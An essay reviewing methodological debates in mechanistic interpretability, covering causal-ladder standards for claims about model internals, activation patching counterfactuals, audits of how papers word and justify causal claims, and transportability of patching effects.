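Automated methods don't remove the choice. A sparse autoencoder finds its features without anyone naming them, but the researcher sets its size. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Features from the larger one also broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one. Preferring sparse features narrows the options, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can score about equally well.

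The name a researcher gives a direction also depends on the examples used to find it. If the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" fit the direction equally well, and the researcher can choose between them only by testing texts that are honest but informal or formal but dishonest.

### Estimand, intervention class, equivalence class

Joshi and colleagues want every claim about a model's internals to specify its estimand, its intervention class and its equivalence class. The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of explanations the available evidence can't distinguish. They illustrate equivalence classes with two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Looking at the filings or weighing them leaves both in the same class, but testing them with a magnet separates them.

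They sort the evidence itself using the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder: association (what occurs together), intervention (what happens when somebody changes something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence from one rung doesn't generally support claims on a higher one. Their running example is refusal.

| Rung | Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
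|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | This edit affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the edit works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

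If steering a model by adding a vector to its activations makes it more polite, the experimenter can control politeness. Before concluding that the model itself represents politeness with that vector, Joshi and colleagues would want to see the effect carry over to other kinds of text, leave unrelated behavior unchanged, and combine correctly with the rest of the computation. Steering vectors many times longer than natural changes in activation can control behavior without meeting that standard.

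### Counterfactuals about activations and about concepts

The third rung is where their account sits uneasily with what a network allows. Their appendix explains why they consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. It follows Pearl's recipe for answering a counterfactual question:

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the unobserved factors behind it.
2. Action: change the variable in question.
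3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the unobserved factors held fixed.

In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have written if layer 5 had held its activations from the Colosseum prompt. They say patching carries out the second step but lacks the structural model that the first and third steps require.

For a patient, the first step is hard because it requires inferring influences on the recovery that nobody recorded. A deterministic forward pass has no unrecorded influences to infer, and its code is the structural model. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activations at layer 5 therefore carries out all three steps and answers the counterfactual question for that prompt.

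If the software sampled the answer, the experimenter also has to reuse the same random numbers. This requires the saved seed, which an outsider using a commercial model may not have. It also requires the same sampling code, because the same random number can select a different token if the code lists the vocabulary in another order.

Their caution still applies to counterfactuals about concepts, since many different activations might count as, for example, not recognizing a request as harmful. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with the effect of weight on survival. Losing weight through exercise has a different effect from losing it through illness, so "the effect of being thinner" has no single value. The consistency assumption of mediation analysis fails here because it requires one outcome for each value of the variable.

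Separating activations from concepts resolves most of the conflict. Testing a counterfactual about a stated activation takes one more run, while testing one about a concept first requires an alignment between the concept and the activations. Sutter and colleagues showed that a perfect score can mean little if that alignment is unrestricted. Counterfactuals about concepts are still partly testable. An experimenter can replace the activation with those from twenty harmless requests in turn. If the model complies every time, it doesn't matter much which of them stands for "harmless". If it complies in eleven runs and refuses in nine, the counterfactual has no single answer at that component, and the researcher needs a better variable.

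Repeating one edit, however many times, cannot show that a component is the only one able to produce a behavior. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, backup heads became important only after the experimenters had knocked out other heads. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a third-rung claim as well, but noising tests it directly for a given prompt and replacement.

### How papers word their claims

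Joshi and colleagues also measured how often papers use stronger language than their methods support. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, which they chose to cover the main methods, not at random. Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers under human supervision and placed each claim's method and wording on the ladder. Their codebook puts probing on the first rung and "encodes" on the third, so a claim from a probing study that a model "encodes" something has a gap of two rungs.

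Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method, 41.1% by one rung and 12.4% by two. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how a reader could take the wording, not whether the findings are wrong or what the authors meant. They counted a claim that a model "may encode" something the same as a claim that it does.

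"About half" is as precise as this estimate can be. When seven language models classified the same claims with the same codebook, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found gaps in 41.9% of them with a fixed prompt. Excluding gaps that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the main figure to 47.0%.

The paper's scale is also inconsistent. Its checklist for other researchers puts "encodes" on the first rung and interchange interventions on the third, while its codebook puts "encodes" on the third and interchange interventions on the second. By the checklist, the probing study with a two-rung gap has no gap. Elsewhere the paper says the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" isn't a mismatch of rungs, though the codebook scores it as one. And if rerunning a prompt settles counterfactuals about activations, some patching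 studies should be on a higher rung than they were given. I still accept the general finding for words like "represents" and "stores", because they express claims about concepts, which a rerun alone doesn't establish. The word "stores" has already caused trouble. Causal tracing had located facts in the middle MLP blocks, but Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that its results did not predict which layers were best to edit.

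### Whether papers state their assumptions

None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's main audit had a section on identification assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately from four areas of research, and a single coder assessed them. Six papers discussed their assumptions in part, and four did not state them at all. The coder also judged that five papers treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, as if it established the causal claim, and that three more did so with caveats.

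At least one of these verdicts is harsh. The audit records no test that could have refuted the study of the indirect-object circuit, but that study tested whether its circuit was complete and reported cases where it was not. Lin and Liu also fault the study for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised in a paper published a year after it.

The extension to 30 papers adds little on the main question because its two coders saw only abstracts and publication details, which made a count of 0 out of 30 almost certain. The coders agreed 57% of the time on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a validation score for an argument, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They take the low agreement as a sign that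 papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but the coders may also have disagreed because they had to guess at the papers' contents from the abstracts.

Their proposal doesn't depend on these counts. They want journals and conferences to ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it.
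3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Econometrics has a similar custom, which Lin and Liu say gave people stated assumptions to argue about, though it did not end disputes about identification. The custom needs some adapting for patching studies. An economist has to list assumptions because the effect can't be computed directly, whereas a patching run gives the effect for the chosen prompts. The assumptions that Lin and Liu list for patching, such as that the targeted components account for all causal pathways, are needed to call the component the mechanism, but not to obtain the NIE. A disclosure section that confused the two would make solid measurements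 look doubtful and might distract readers from the interpretation, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering. They reply that the rule covers only papers that use causal language, and that engineering papers can describe their results without it. The second is that formal requirements are premature. They reply that authors already rely on these assumptions and would only have to write them down. The third is that sections that state assumptions could turn into boilerplate. They concede this and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

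### Usefulness as the test

A more radical objection is that researchers don't need to establish what a vector represents. Neel Nanda and colleagues set out this pragmatic view in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. On this view, a probe that catches more harmful requests than any alternative is a good probe, even if the model doesn't use the direction it reads.

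This has the advantage of being checkable. Joshi and colleagues accept the criticism that scores for sparsity or reconstruction are little evidence of what a model learned, but they object that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real one. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. They argue that the training examples had not determined which features should generalize.

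The pragmatic and causal views are closer than this suggests. Someone who takes the pragmatic view can and should test a probe on new data. The causal account is meant to also predict which changes in the data will break the probe before those changes happen, but Joshi and colleagues admit that nobody has yet shown it can. Until somebody does, its advantage is mostly in situations where the relevant test can't be run, for instance because the jailbreak doesn't exist yet.

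### Effects on other prompts

Most readers of a patching study want to know whether the effect holds for prompts outside the study. Joshi and colleagues collect several warnings. The effects of editing a model's stored facts can disappear when someone paraphrases the question. Circuits that explain a behavior on one set of prompts have proved brittle on others, and directions that give accurate probes don't always steer the model reliably. Effects can also vary a great deal between prompts within one task, as they did for most heads in the indirect-object circuit.

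Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of when causal effects carry over from one setting to another, which they call transportability. In the simplest case, the effect is stable within each type of prompt and only the mix of types changes. The effect in the new setting is then

effect in new setting = Σ_z (effect for type z) × (share of type z in the new setting)

Suppose noising a head lowers the refusal rate by 30 points on short requests and by 2 points on long ones. In a test set with 90% short requests, the average effect is 27.2 points. If only 20% of users' requests are short, the average effect for users is 7.6 points, even though the model and the head are the same. Readers can work this out only if the study reports the effect for each type of request as well as the average.

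The formula needs an effect for every type of prompt that occurs in the new setting, which is the overlap requirement again. Researchers can't apply it to a type that nobody has tested, such as a request in another language or a new jailbreak. For those, they either run the patch again or rely on a claim about the mechanism.
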